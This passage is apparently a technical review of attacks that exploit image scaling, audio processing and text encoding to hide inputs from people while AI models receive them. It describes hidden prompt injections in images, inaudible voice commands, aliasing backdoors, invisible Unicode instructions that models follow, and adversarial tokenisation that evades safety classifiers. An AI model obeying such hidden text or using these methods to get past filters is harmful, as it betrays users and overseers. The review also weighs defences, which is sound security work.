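Trail of Bits' pictures are fixed once built. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, proposed adjusting the picture after each reply from the model. They tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20 images, some as large as 4,368 by 4,368 pixels. Their program adds noise, sends the picture and computes a score:

R = 10·s − 0.5·d − 0.2·(1 − c)

Here s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, d is the visible change to the picture, and c is the model's confidence. The program then searches for higher-scoring noise for up to 50 rounds. In 100 trials of each search method, hill climbing, which keeps a change only if the score improves, succeeded 87% of the time. A genetic algorithm, which combines and varies several candidates, succeeded in 91% of trials.

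These figures are hard to trust. The abstract instead gives 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt, but this comparison doesn't appear in the results section. The search starts from random noise, and the paper doesn't explain how it produces readable instructions. A picture of the largest size has about 57 million colour values, far too many to arrange into text by trial and error in a few dozen rounds. The query counts are also inconsistent, because hill climbing took an average of 23.4 rounds, each of which needs a reply from the model, but only 12.47 queries per trial.

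Some attacks may also have counted as successful without the model following a hidden instruction. Zeeshan and Satti give the same 87% and 91% as the rates at which the model gave an unintended classification or response, which noise alone could cause. They call the changes imperceptible but didn't test this with people. The average change corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 21 dB for hill climbing and 23 dB for the genetic algorithm, both below the 25 dB that Quiring and colleagues required for a close match to the original.

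### Text that models read only in tiny pictures

A larger and more careful experiment used a different way to hide the text. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated new pictures instead of altering existing ones:

1. Draw the instruction as black letters on white.
2. Have an image generator produce a detailed scene, such as dense leaves or woven cloth, whose light and dark areas follow the letters.
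3. Shrink the picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64.
4. Ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, what it can read in each version. Keep the picture if the model misses the instruction in the large version and finds it in the small one.
5. Train the generator further on the pictures that passed, and repeat.

They then made 300 test pictures from 30 instructions and 10 kinds of scene, and tried them on four commercial models without adjusting the pictures to any model. Each model had to describe the picture and any text in it. A fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the descriptions with the hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the instruction was missing from the description of the 512-pixel picture and present in the description of the smaller one.

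| Model | Success at 64 × 64 | Success at 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.8% | 17.7% |

An existing generator that builds text-like patterns into scenes had an average success rate of 41.1% at 64 by 64 pixels. The average for Zhao and colleagues' own pictures fell to 6.9% at 224 by 224, the input size of many older classifiers, and to 5.6% at 336 by 336. The researchers shrank the pictures themselves and describe the 64-pixel version as a stress test. It has only one sixty-fourth as many pixels as the original, so the high success rates apply to services that shrink pictures very heavily.

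The test also measures disagreement between two of a model's replies, so it doesn't show whether people would miss the text. A person might easily read letters that the model left out of its description. The letters might also become clear from across a room, because stepping back from a picture hides fine detail much as shrinking it does. Zhao and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that people can't see the text, and they didn't test this with viewers, as Quiring and colleagues did.

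Success rates also depend on how strictly the judge compares the texts. In a separate test of defences on 70 pictures, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time when partial matches counted and 15.7% when the judge required an exact match.

Zhao and colleagues ran a further experiment to distinguish reading an instruction from acting on it. They put the pictures on web pages and had AI agents, which can click and type, use those pages.

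| Agent | Pictures | Reported the hidden instruction | Took a related action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Baseline | 37.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Zhao and colleagues | 67.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | Zhao and colleagues | 30.3% | 3.7% |

If each agent saw all 300 pictures, harmful actions rose by five or six cases per agent. The agents read the hidden text far more often than they acted on it, so a high rate of recovered text is weak evidence that an attacker could often take control. Other agents, or instructions better suited to the task, might give different results.

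### Choosing a safer scaling algorithm

Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable algorithm, because attacks aren't limited to the three algorithms that Anamorpher supports. Quiring et al. and Gao et al. instead recommend scaling methods that use every pixel, such as area scaling.

Area scaling barely reduced the success rate of the attack using Zhao and colleagues' pictures, from 68% to 67%. A median filter, blurring, JPEG compression and random masking made almost no difference either. These pictures probably don't depend on aliasing, because the letters in them are part of the broad pattern of light and dark, which survives averaging.

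### Limiting sizes and showing the result

Trail of Bits would prefer that services limit the dimensions of uploads rather than shrink images. If the limit matches what the model can take, the model gets the same image the user sees, but users have to shrink large photographs themselves. A looser limit still helps, because aliasing attacks are harder to hide when images are shrunk less.

If a service has to resize images, Trail of Bits recommends always showing the user the fully processed image that the model will receive, including in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the full-resolution upload, which misled users about what the model received. But even a correct preview helps only if somebody looks at it, and an agent that collects images from websites on its own may have no user watching.

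Zhao and colleagues' ScaleGuard automates a similar comparison between the 512-pixel picture and nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three algorithms. It rejects the picture if text missing from the large version keeps appearing in the small ones. This reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 pictures, and ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 harmless ones. After the researchers retrained their generator once on pictures that had passed ScaleGuard, the defence reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new pictures. A more persistent attacker might do better, and a model has to read ten images for each upload.

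### Confirming sensitive actions

Neither smaller uploads nor previews stop a model from following plainly visible text. Trail of Bits therefore considers the strongest defence to be a system designed to limit the damage from any prompt injection. In particular, text in an image shouldn't be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user asked to confirm emailing calendar data to an unknown address would have had a clear reason to refuse.

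User confirmation works regardless of how an instruction reached the model, but people can switch it off or approve too much. Gemini CLI lets users approve a tool once, always allow that tool, or always allow every tool from the same server. Someone who chose the last option for a harmless task would get no warning if a hidden instruction later made the assistant use another tool on that server. Trail of Bits also notes that earlier attacks on coding assistants bypassed confirmation by changing the assistant's configuration, so the software has to protect those settings too. Confirmation doesn't stop an attacker who only wants a misleading answer, such as a false summary of a document, because the assistant can write one without using a tool.

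## Resampling, microphones and feature extraction in audio systems

Before a model receives sound, a microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, a converter samples the voltage, and software may change the sample rate and usually computes a spectrogram. An image-scaling attack needs a predictable step that gives the model a different version of the input from the one people receive, and the result of that step must depend on only a small part of the input. Some audio steps come close to meeting these conditions, but resampling, the audio step most similar to image downscaling, usually doesn't.

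### Folding inaudible tones into the speech range

Many devices record 48,000 samples a second (48 kHz), while speech models commonly take audio at 16 kHz. The crudest way to convert between them is to keep every third sample. Between two kept samples, a 21 kHz tone completes 1.3125 cycles and a 5 kHz tone completes 0.3125. The kept samples are the same with or without the extra whole cycle, so the 21 kHz tone becomes a 5 kHz tone. People hear frequencies from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz, so a listener would not hear the tone in the original file, but the model would receive a clearly audible one.

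More generally, sampling at a rate r turns a tone of frequency f into one of frequency |f − k·r|, where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. An anti-aliasing filter prevents this by removing everything above half the new rate (here 8 kHz), including the 21 kHz tone, before the software drops any samples.

Without the filter, an attacker could use the range between 20 kHz, the upper limit of hearing, and 24 kHz, the highest frequency that a 48 kHz file can hold. Resampling to 16 kHz would shift this range to between 4 and 8 kHz, above most of the frequencies that make speech intelligible. An adversarial perturbation could use that band, but a spoken command would lose most of its content. An 8 kHz telephone system would be more vulnerable, because the same range would shift to between 0 and 4 kHz, in reverse order. The attacker could place each frequency f of a command at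 24 kHz − f, and resampling would restore the whole command. For example, a 1 kHz component would be placed at 23 kHz and return to 1 kHz.

A 23 kHz tone would hide the attack better than image scaling does, because people can see the changed pixels in a picture if they zoom in but can't hear the tone however closely they listen.

The standard resampling functions in torchaudio and librosa, two widely used Python libraries, apply the filter by default. Torchaudio's filter widens with the downsampling ratio, as Pillow's kernels do for images, and at three to one it covers about 36 input samples for each output sample. A developer can still create the weakness by slicing an array to keep every third sample, or by choosing one of librosa's faster methods that don't filter.

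In the abstract of its talk at the 2025 Black Hat Europe security conference, Trail of Bits listed audio transformations among the steps that can allow prompt injection. The firm named the products it attacked through image scaling but gave no result for audio, so the abstract isn't evidence of a working attack on resampling.

### Ultrasound that a microphone turns into speech

DolphinAttack, published in 2017, gave voice assistants commands that people couldn't hear. It works before any software runs, because a microphone doesn't respond to sound in exact proportion. A simple model of its output y for a sound x is

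y = a₁x + a₂x²

where a₂ is much smaller than a₁. The attacker takes a spoken command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, as an AM radio station does with a radio wave:

x(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

If f is 30 kHz and the command contains frequencies up to 8 kHz, the sound lies between 22 and 38 kHz, above the range of hearing. Squaring it gives

x² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

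The second part is centred on 60 kHz, and the microphone's electronics filter it out along with the original ultrasound. What remains is

a₂ · (½ + m + ½m²)

The constant carries no sound, the middle term is the command at its normal frequencies, and the last term is distortion. For example, if a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.01 and m peaks at 0.2, the command peaks at 0.002 and the distortion at 0.0002, a tenth as much.

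This part of the output depends on the square of the input, so doubling the amplitude of the ultrasound makes the recovered command four times as strong. For the same reason, the command fades quickly as the attacker moves away. SurfingAttack (2020) instead attacked voice assistants with ultrasonic guided waves, which travel along a solid material.

An anti-aliasing filter in the resampling software can't stop DolphinAttack, because the command is already at speech frequencies when the software receives it. A filter would have to remove the ultrasound before it reaches the part of the microphone that distorts the sound. According to *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a microphone that suppresses ultrasound would eliminate DolphinAttack, but a software update can't add one to a phone already in use. Software might still detect the distortion, because squaring speech produces energy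 at very low frequencies, where a normal voice has little.

Du and colleagues also describe defences that check whether a live person is speaking. One uses Wi-Fi signals to detect movement and accepts commands only when somebody is moving. Another compares the sound with vibrations that a wearable device picks up from the user's body. They point out that people can speak without moving noticeably and may not want to wear the device.

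DolphinAttack has a similar effect to an image-scaling attack. People and the model receive different versions of the input, and the model correctly recognizes the one it receives. However, the added sound can be very strong as long as it stays outside the range of human hearing.

### Waves too low to hear

Sounds below 20 Hz are also inaudible at ordinary levels. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they disrupt audio-language models. The attack uses one fixed wave that switches between frequencies from 5 to 20 Hz, in bursts separated by pauses. The researchers based the length of the bursts on how one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, distributes its attention over speech, and the order of the frequencies on how the spectrum of recorded speech changes over time. They then used the wave unchanged on six models.

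The largest effects were on a test that asks the model to name a speaker's emotion. The table gives the model's accuracy on 100 recordings and compares the inaudible wave with audible random noise.

| Model | Clean | Random noise | 5–20 Hz wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio2 Mini | 75% | 12% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29% | 12% | 8% |
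| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-audio-mini | 9% | 2% | 0% |

StepAudio2 Mini's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points with the wave and 63 with random noise, a difference of only four recordings. The speech in this dataset covers eight emotions, so guessing would score about 12.5%. The wave and the noise therefore each removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing. GPT-audio-mini scored worse than guessing even without interference. On a broader set of questions about speech, music and other sounds, the wave lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, about as much as random noise did.

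Listeners rated the audibility of the low-frequency wave at 1.33 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.17 for clean recordings. The wave may have been hard to hear partly because of their equipment, since ordinary headphones and loudspeakers reproduce such low frequencies weakly.

The same weakness would make the attack hard to deliver. Zhang and colleagues simulated what the microphone would receive instead of playing the wave through the air. They cite measurements showing that small loudspeakers, electret microphones and phones retain some response in this range. They also cite an experiment in which instruments detected infrasound from a special rotary source 3.8 kilometres away. These findings show that delivery is physically possible, but not that an attacker could make the wave strong enough at a phone across a room.

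Zhang and colleagues report that their defence worked better than suppressing low frequencies, even though speech contains almost nothing below 20 Hz. Their defence detects an unusual share of low-frequency energy and prompts the user to repeat the sentence. With a clean second recording, the average accuracy of the six models rose from 28.5% to 46.1%. The advantage over a filter is surprising, since a filter should restore speech that has only had a low-frequency wave added to it. The wave may have been strong enough to push the recording past its maximum level, which would damage the speech itself.

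Unlike DolphinAttack, this wave carries no message, so the attacker can disrupt the model's answer but not choose it.

### Different sounds with the same features

Feature extraction resembles image scaling more closely because it discards most of the signal by design. A recogniser that computes a spectrogram keeps the strength of each frequency but discards its phase (the wave's position within its cycle), so many different sounds produce the same spectrogram.

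Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, used this to turn recorded commands into noise that recognisers still transcribe correctly. They made four kinds of change, which an attacker can combine:

- reversing the order of the samples within short windows
- giving each frequency a random phase but keeping its strength
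- adding loud high-frequency sound
- speeding up the recording

Reversal works because it changes a window's waveform but keeps the magnitudes of its Fourier transform. For example, the transform of a window with the four samples 3, 1, 0, 2 gives four complex numbers with magnitudes 6, 3.16, 0 and 3.16. The reversed window, 2, 0, 1, 3, gives exactly the same magnitudes. Over a whole recording, the match is only approximate, because a recogniser's frames overlap and don't line up with the attacker's windows. The jumps between reversed windows make the speech choppy and hard for a listener to understand.

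An attacker can exploit the same loss of information by randomising phases. The Fourier transform represents each frequency by a pair of numbers, a and b, and the recogniser keeps only √(a² + b²). The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both give 5, so the attacker can replace one with the other.

Recognisers usually apply a low-pass filter, which prevents aliasing and removes frequencies above the range of speech. Abdullah and colleagues put the cut-off at 8 kHz or higher in most cases. An attacker can exploit this filter by covering a command with loud sound above the cut-off. The listener hears the covering sound, but the filter removes it before the command reaches the model. Similarly, the visible picture in an image-scaling attack consists mostly of pixels that the scaling software discards.

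Abdullah and colleagues tested their sounds on 12 speech and speaker recognition models, including seven commercial ones from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM. They report making more than 20,000 working sounds and successfully attacking all 12 models without knowing any model's parameters. Each sound took seconds to make. The sounds also worked with several combinations of loudspeakers and microphones, although the attack scenario assumes a distance of only about 30 centimetres.

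The attacks worked across so many models because most of them compute similar features, just as many image classifiers share a few scaling algorithms. Most attacks built on one recogniser's gradients fail on other recognisers, but these attacks avoid that problem. Abdullah and colleagues argue that making the model more robust won't help much, because it receives almost the same features from the noise as from the original command.

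These attacks can't hide a command inside normal speech. The listener hears harsh noise and may wonder where it comes from, even without recognising any words. The attacks therefore resemble the weaker form of image-scaling attack, in which the full-size image may be meaningless to people. The attacker also has to start from a recording that the recogniser already transcribes correctly.

*Cocaine Noodles*, published in 2015, used this idea before these tests. It extracted acoustic features from a spoken command and turned them back into sound. The result kept enough of the features for a recogniser to identify the command, but lost enough other detail that people had trouble understanding it.

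### Aliasing inside the network

Some recognisers, such as Wav2Vec 2.0, take the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram, but they still downsample it inside the network. A convolutional layer computes a weighted sum over a short window of samples, then moves the window along. If the window moves two samples at a time, the layer has a stride of 2 and produces half as many outputs as inputs. Image networks use strided layers too, including the first layer of a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches. Strided layers generally have no anti-aliasing filter.

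An attacker can't exploit this just by altering the input, as is possible with image scaling. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that the layer combines neighbouring values before it skips any, which cancels the kind of change a scaling attack makes. They instead altered the layer's weights so that it would ignore part of its input.

Suppose a layer averages four samples, weighting each by 0.25, and an attacker changes the weights to 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. Neighbouring samples in ordinary sound are similar, so the output hardly changes. For the values 10, 11, 12 and 13, the original layer gives 11.5 and the altered one gives 11. But with a stride of 2, the altered layer reads only every other sample. If the attacker raises the two samples it reads by 20 each, its output rises by 20, while the original layer's output would rise by only 10.

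The attacker replaces each set of weights w with wP, where the matrix P describes a simple resampling of the window. Wei and colleagues search for a P that suits the particular layer, requiring each row to add up to one and each output value to depend only on nearby samples. A penalty keeps P close to the identity matrix so that the model still works on normal inputs. The search needs no training data and does not change the rest of the network.

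To use the backdoor, the attacker optimises a small change to one recording until the altered layer responds as it would to a different, target recording. At first this mixed the two recordings, so the target speech was audible. Wei and colleagues fixed this by ignoring frequencies above 5,600 Hz when measuring how much the recording had changed, which pushed the perturbation into those frequencies.

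The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on Wav2Vec 2.0, more than 97% on the face recogniser FaceNet, and 94% to 100% on a vision transformer with four image datasets. It also still worked after fine-tuning, because developers who adapt a downloaded model usually leave its first layers mostly unchanged. Input filtering and weight smoothing weren't reliable defences, since an attacker could design the backdoor to withstand them, and both could noticeably reduce the model's accuracy.

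An attacker can therefore use aliasing to control a speech system, but only if the victim downloads a model that the attacker has altered, whereas image-scaling attacks work on unmodified software.

### Downsampling as a defence

Downscaling delivers the attack in images, but audio researchers have more often used downsampling to break attacks. Resampling removes the highest frequencies and recalculates the rest, which disrupts an ordinary audio perturbation because it depends on precise values across many samples and frequencies. The speech usually survives because most of it lies lower in the spectrum. Changing the sample rate by a fifth stopped Sadasivan and colleagues' recorded attack on Qwen2-Audio in the same way.

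Du and colleagues tested this on their own attack, which uses particle swarm optimisation to find noise. The method keeps a group of candidate noises and repeatedly moves each one towards the best found so far. Reducing the sample rate to 0.8 of the original lowered the attack's success rate to 20%. Replacing each sample with the average of its neighbours left success rates between 4.9% and 28.5% on three datasets. Du and colleagues warn that both defences can distort the speech. More importantly, the attacks in these tests weren't designed to get past either defence.

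*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses downsampling to detect attacks rather than repair them. The program reduces a recording from 16 kHz to 6 kHz, restores the original rate by interpolation, and transcribes both the original and the resampled recording. It reports an attack if the number of character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer transcript, exceeds a threshold. Quiring and colleagues' method for images similarly shrinks and enlarges a picture, but it looks for a hidden picture that appears after shrinking, while WaveGuard looks for a hidden phrase that disappears after downsampling.

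The detector classified 100% of recordings correctly on Carlini and Wagner's attack and on both the masked and the room-resistant attacks by Qin and colleagues. It was right 88% of the time on an untargeted universal perturbation. This kind of attack only damages the transcript, so the two versions differ less than when the attacker has replaced the whole sentence.

Hussain and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack. It adds a second CTC loss, so that the target phrase t has to come out of both versions:

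minimise c · ‖δ‖² + ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε

Here g is the defence's transformation. Of the five transformations tested on DeepSpeech, quantisation rounds every sample to one of 64 levels, and filtering weakens the lowest and highest frequencies. Mel inversion computes a spectrogram and rebuilds the sound from it with newly estimated phases. Linear predictive coding describes the speech with a model of the vocal tract and then resynthesises it.

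The table gives the peak level of the noise relative to the speech and the attack's success rate after the transformation. Guessing would give a detection accuracy of 50%.

| Transformation | Noise level | Success after transformation | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling to 6 kHz | −32.7 dB | 78% | 50% |
| Quantisation | −36.7 dB | 81% | 50% |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 72% | 50% |
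| Mel inversion | −29.4 dB | 0% | 95.5% |
| Mel inversion, louder noise | −15.1 dB | 31% | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | −29.4 dB | 0% | 86% |
| Linear predictive coding, louder noise | −16.7 dB | 73% | 50% |

Without a defence, the attack needed noise at only −45.3 dB. Downsampling forced the attacker to make the noise about four times as strong, but it was still slightly quieter than the average in Carlini and Wagner's original experiments. The detector then became useless, because the attacker had optimised the two transcripts of an attacked recording to match, and they differed less than those of a normal recording.

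Mel inversion and linear predictive coding were harder to defeat. Defeating them completely required noise at about 15 to 18% of the speech's peak, which listeners would hear clearly. Both transformations keep mainly the information that people use to understand speech, so a perturbation has to change something audible to survive. *Cocaine Noodles* used a process close to mel inversion for an attack, to make commands unintelligible to people.

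These results don't put a firm limit on what an attacker can do. The attack tested each recording with the real transformation but computed gradients with an approximation. For mel inversion and linear predictive coding, a cruder approximation that treated the transformation as if it had changed nothing didn't work at all. A better approximation than Hussain and colleagues' might succeed with quieter noise.

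## Character encoding and tokenisation in text systems

Text passes through several fixed steps before it reaches a language model, just as an image passes through resizing code. Language models accept text of different lengths, so none of these steps shrinks it to a fixed size. Attackers instead mostly exploit differences between the characters stored in a file and the shapes shown on a screen.

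### From stored characters to embeddings

A text file stores each character as a number. Unicode, the standard used for nearly all modern text, had assigned numbers to 143,859 characters as of 2021. To display the text, software draws a shape, or glyph, for each character. This loses information, because the Latin "a" (number U+0061) and the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) usually look identical. A text model works from the numbers, so it receives these two letters as different inputs.

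UTF-8, a common storage format, writes each character's number as one to four bytes without losing information. Some programs then normalise the text, replacing equivalent characters with a standard form. *Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers variants of a character, such as superscripts and joined letters. The normalisation form NFKC standardises both kinds.

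An author can write "ﬁnal" with the single character "ﬁ", which gives the word four characters. Unicode's NFKC normalisation replaces that character with "f" and "i", which gives the usual five. But if an attacker writes "finаl" with a Cyrillic "а", NFKC leaves it unchanged, because Unicode treats the Cyrillic and Latin letters as belonging to different alphabets. NFKC loses information, since nobody can tell afterwards which form of "fi" the author used. This is usually harmless, but NFKC also turns "10²" into "102", which changes the value.

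A byte-level tokeniser starts with one token for each of the 256 possible bytes. Byte-pair encoding, the most common method, then adds longer tokens by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair. Joining a text's tokens restores the text exactly, so tokenisation loses no information. Neither does looking up the embeddings, provided that each token has a different vector.

Image scaling has no direct counterpart in byte-level tokenisation, because the tokeniser keeps every character, while scaling code may skip most of a picture's pixels. A message twice as long produces about twice as many tokens. An attacker can therefore give the model a second message only by putting it in the text, where a program that checks the characters can find it.

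### Characters that look alike, disappear or change places

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of change that leave the displayed text looking the same:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen.
- Look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, replace ordinary letters.
- Reordering characters, which exist so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear alongside English, make the screen show text in a different order from the file.
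- Deletion characters, such as the backspace, hide a neighbouring character that remains in the file.

In one example, the screen showed a request to send money to account 1234, but the file contained "4321" between reordering characters, which reversed the digits on screen. A translation model translated the request into French with the account number 4321.

Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution, an evolutionary search that needs only the model's outputs, to find effective changes. They attacked eight systems, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, with up to five edits per text. The table shows the best results for attacks meant to produce a chosen label.

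| Task | Model | Highest success rate | Effect of invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | RoBERTa | 80.0% | Harmful |
| Finding names in a text | BERT | 90.2% | None |
| Identifying emotions | DistilBERT | 79.2% | None |

The first result is weaker than it looks because one of the three target labels was always the correct one, so about 33% of attempts would succeed without any edits. For names, an attempt counted as a success if a single word received the chosen label. The attack still reached 79.6% on RoBERTa when it received only the final label, so it barely depended on the model's confidence scores.

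Boucher and colleagues suggest that invisible characters had no effect on some models because their tokenisers ignored the characters or because the training data included them. The first explanation is more likely for BERT and DistilBERT, whose standard tokeniser deletes such characters.

These changes also survive outside the laboratory. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact in text messages and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. In 2018, attackers put zero-width characters in links to get phishing emails past Microsoft's Office 365 filters, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021). A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same query with 250 invisible characters returned none. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later demonstrated attacks on Google, Bing and an open-source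 search engine in *Boosting Big Brother*.

Invisible characters can push a model's answer in either direction. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Zero-width characters stopped a RoBERTa detector from catching any machine-written text. They had the opposite effect on a detector based on word probabilities, which flagged 98% of human writing with zero-width characters added, at a setting that flagged 1% of ordinary human writing. Anyone who tested that detector only on altered machine text would have concluded that the attack improved it.

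Invisible characters can also carry a whole message. Unicode's Tags block contains an invisible counterpart of every printable ASCII character. Almost no font displays these characters, but according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading language models read them as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. Two zero-width characters can also serve as the zeros and ones of a binary code. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested both this method and the tags on five leading language models. Of all the text attacks, these most resemble the pictures in Trail of Bits' demonstrations in effect, because the user sees harmless material while the model receives an instruction.

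### Splitting the same words into different tokens

*TokenBreak* (2025) attacks classifiers, such as spam filters and prompt-injection detectors, that protect another system. The attacker adds letters to revealing words so that the tokeniser splits them differently. A person or the language model behind the filter can still understand the message.

Suppose a spam filter has learned to react to the token "lottery", and a spammer writes "slottery". WordPiece, the tokeniser used with BERT, takes the longest token that matches the start of the word and then continues with the rest. If its vocabulary contains "slot" and "tery", it produces those two, and the filter never receives "lottery". A Unigram tokeniser instead compares the probabilities of complete splits. With made-up probabilities, the two candidates are:

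| Split | Probability |
|---|---|
| "slot" + "tery" | 0.0002 × 0.000001 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| "s" + "lottery" | 0.01 × 0.0005 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Unigram therefore produces the second split and keeps the revealing token. In tests on nine classifiers, the attack worked on models with WordPiece or byte-pair encoding but not on those with Unigram. *TokenBreak* proposes running a Unigram tokeniser first and converting its tokens into the classifier's own, which avoids retraining the classifier. Unigram isn't safe in general, though, because an earlier attack targeted models that use it.

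*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes an attack that changes how text is split into tokens but leaves the text itself unchanged. A tokeniser always splits a given string in the same way, but other splits can spell the same string. If the vocabulary contains every piece, "cat" has four possible splits: "cat", "c" + "at", "ca" + "t" and "c" + "a" + "t". The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

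The attack starts with a harmful request in its standard split into tokens and tries all the small changes to that split. It keeps the one that most raises the probability of a compliant opening, then repeats. The goal is the same as in GCG, but the attacker adds no suffix. The table gives scores on AdvBench from StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully a reply answers a harmful request.

| Model | Standard split | GCG | Adversarial split |
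|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.275 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.214 |

Other attacks did better on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The adversarial splits also helped requests get past safety classifiers, though Geh and colleagues hadn't optimised them for that. Llama Guard missed 16.15% of requests, up from 3.27%. Geh and colleagues suggest that models learn to understand many splits during initial training, while the much smaller amount of safety training covers only the standard split.

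The attacker has to submit tokens directly, so the attack fails on any service that accepts only strings. A service that accepts tokens can remove the attack by joining them into a string and splitting it again, because the tokeniser always gives a string its standard split. Geh and colleagues object that this loses information when several tokens stand for the same string, as 8,381 pairs do in Gemma 2, but the attack would still fail.

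### Steps that discard text

Some text systems, especially older classifiers, discard information before the text reaches the model. Quiring and colleagues list lowercasing, stemming and stop-word removal as preprocessing steps for text, alongside scaling for images. Lowercasing turns "US" into "us". Stemming cuts words to a shared root, and one common method reduces both "university" and "universal" to "univers". Stop-word removal deletes very common words, and some lists include "not", which turns "the film was not good" into "film good".

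A tokeniser with a limited vocabulary may replace every word it can't represent with the same unknown-word token, so an attacker can erase a word from the model's input by adding a character that the vocabulary lacks. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) describes an extreme case, in which removing all the spaces from a hateful comment can make a word-based classifier treat the whole comment as one token. Byte-level tokenisers avoid this problem because they can represent any character.

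Truncation cuts off whatever exceeds a model's maximum input length. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so a BERT classifier that truncates a 5,000-token document processes only about 10% of it. An attacker can start with harmless text and put the forbidden material after the limit. Developers can prevent this by dividing long documents and checking every part.

### How each case compares with image scaling

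The table applies the three conditions for an image-scaling attack to each case. For the first three rows, the relevant step is displaying the text.

| Case | People and model receive different versions | Fixed, predictable step | A small part controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | Yes | Yes, apart from differences between fonts | No, the screen draws each character separately |
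| Invisible characters | Yes | Yes | No, but hidden text can be any length |
| Reordering characters | Yes | Yes | Yes, a few can rearrange a passage |
| Added letters | No, people can see them | Yes | Yes, within a word |
| Adversarial splits | Only the split differs | No, the attacker bypasses the tokeniser | No |
| NFKC and lowercasing | Yes, slightly | Yes | No, each character changes separately |
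| Stop-word removal and stemming | Yes | Yes | No, each word changes separately |
| Unknown-word tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, one character can erase a word |
| Truncation | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a long document |

In an image-scaling attack, people see the full image and the model receives a reduced version. Look-alike, invisible and reordering characters reverse this, because the display loses information and people see the reduced version of the text.

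Unknown-word tokens and truncation meet all three conditions, but they only let an attacker remove text from what the model receives. Removing a word such as "not" can still reverse a sentence's meaning. An attacker might also combine truncation with invisible characters. If the tokeniser keeps them, several hundred at the start of a document could fill the input limit, and a classifier would receive none of the visible text.

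### Filtering characters

Shill and Nandi combined the removal of zero-width characters with NFKC normalisation and a table that replaces look-alikes with ordinary letters. This restored the exact original of 97% of texts with added zero-width characters and lowered the probability-based detector's false positive rate from 98.5% to 1.0%.

Look-alike characters need a table that maps them to Latin letters, because NFKC normalisation doesn't change them. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced 20% of the characters in machine-written texts with look-alikes, and 41% of the texts evaded a RoBERTa detector. NFKC left that rate unchanged, but mapping the look-alikes to Latin letters reduced it to 2%. They tested only one main detector and only English texts.

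Shill and Nandi compared their table of 47 character pairs with Unicode's full list of confusable characters. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the shorter table, but it raised false positives on unaltered human writing for four of the nine detectors. Unicode's list is meant for comparing strings, and it also changes some ordinary letters, such as "m" to "rn".

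Replacing look-alike characters causes more errors outside English. Mapping Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters turns the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into "cop". A filter can avoid this by changing only words that mix alphabets. It would still catch "finаl" written with a Cyrillic "а", but it would miss an English word that an attacker spelled entirely with Cyrillic letters.

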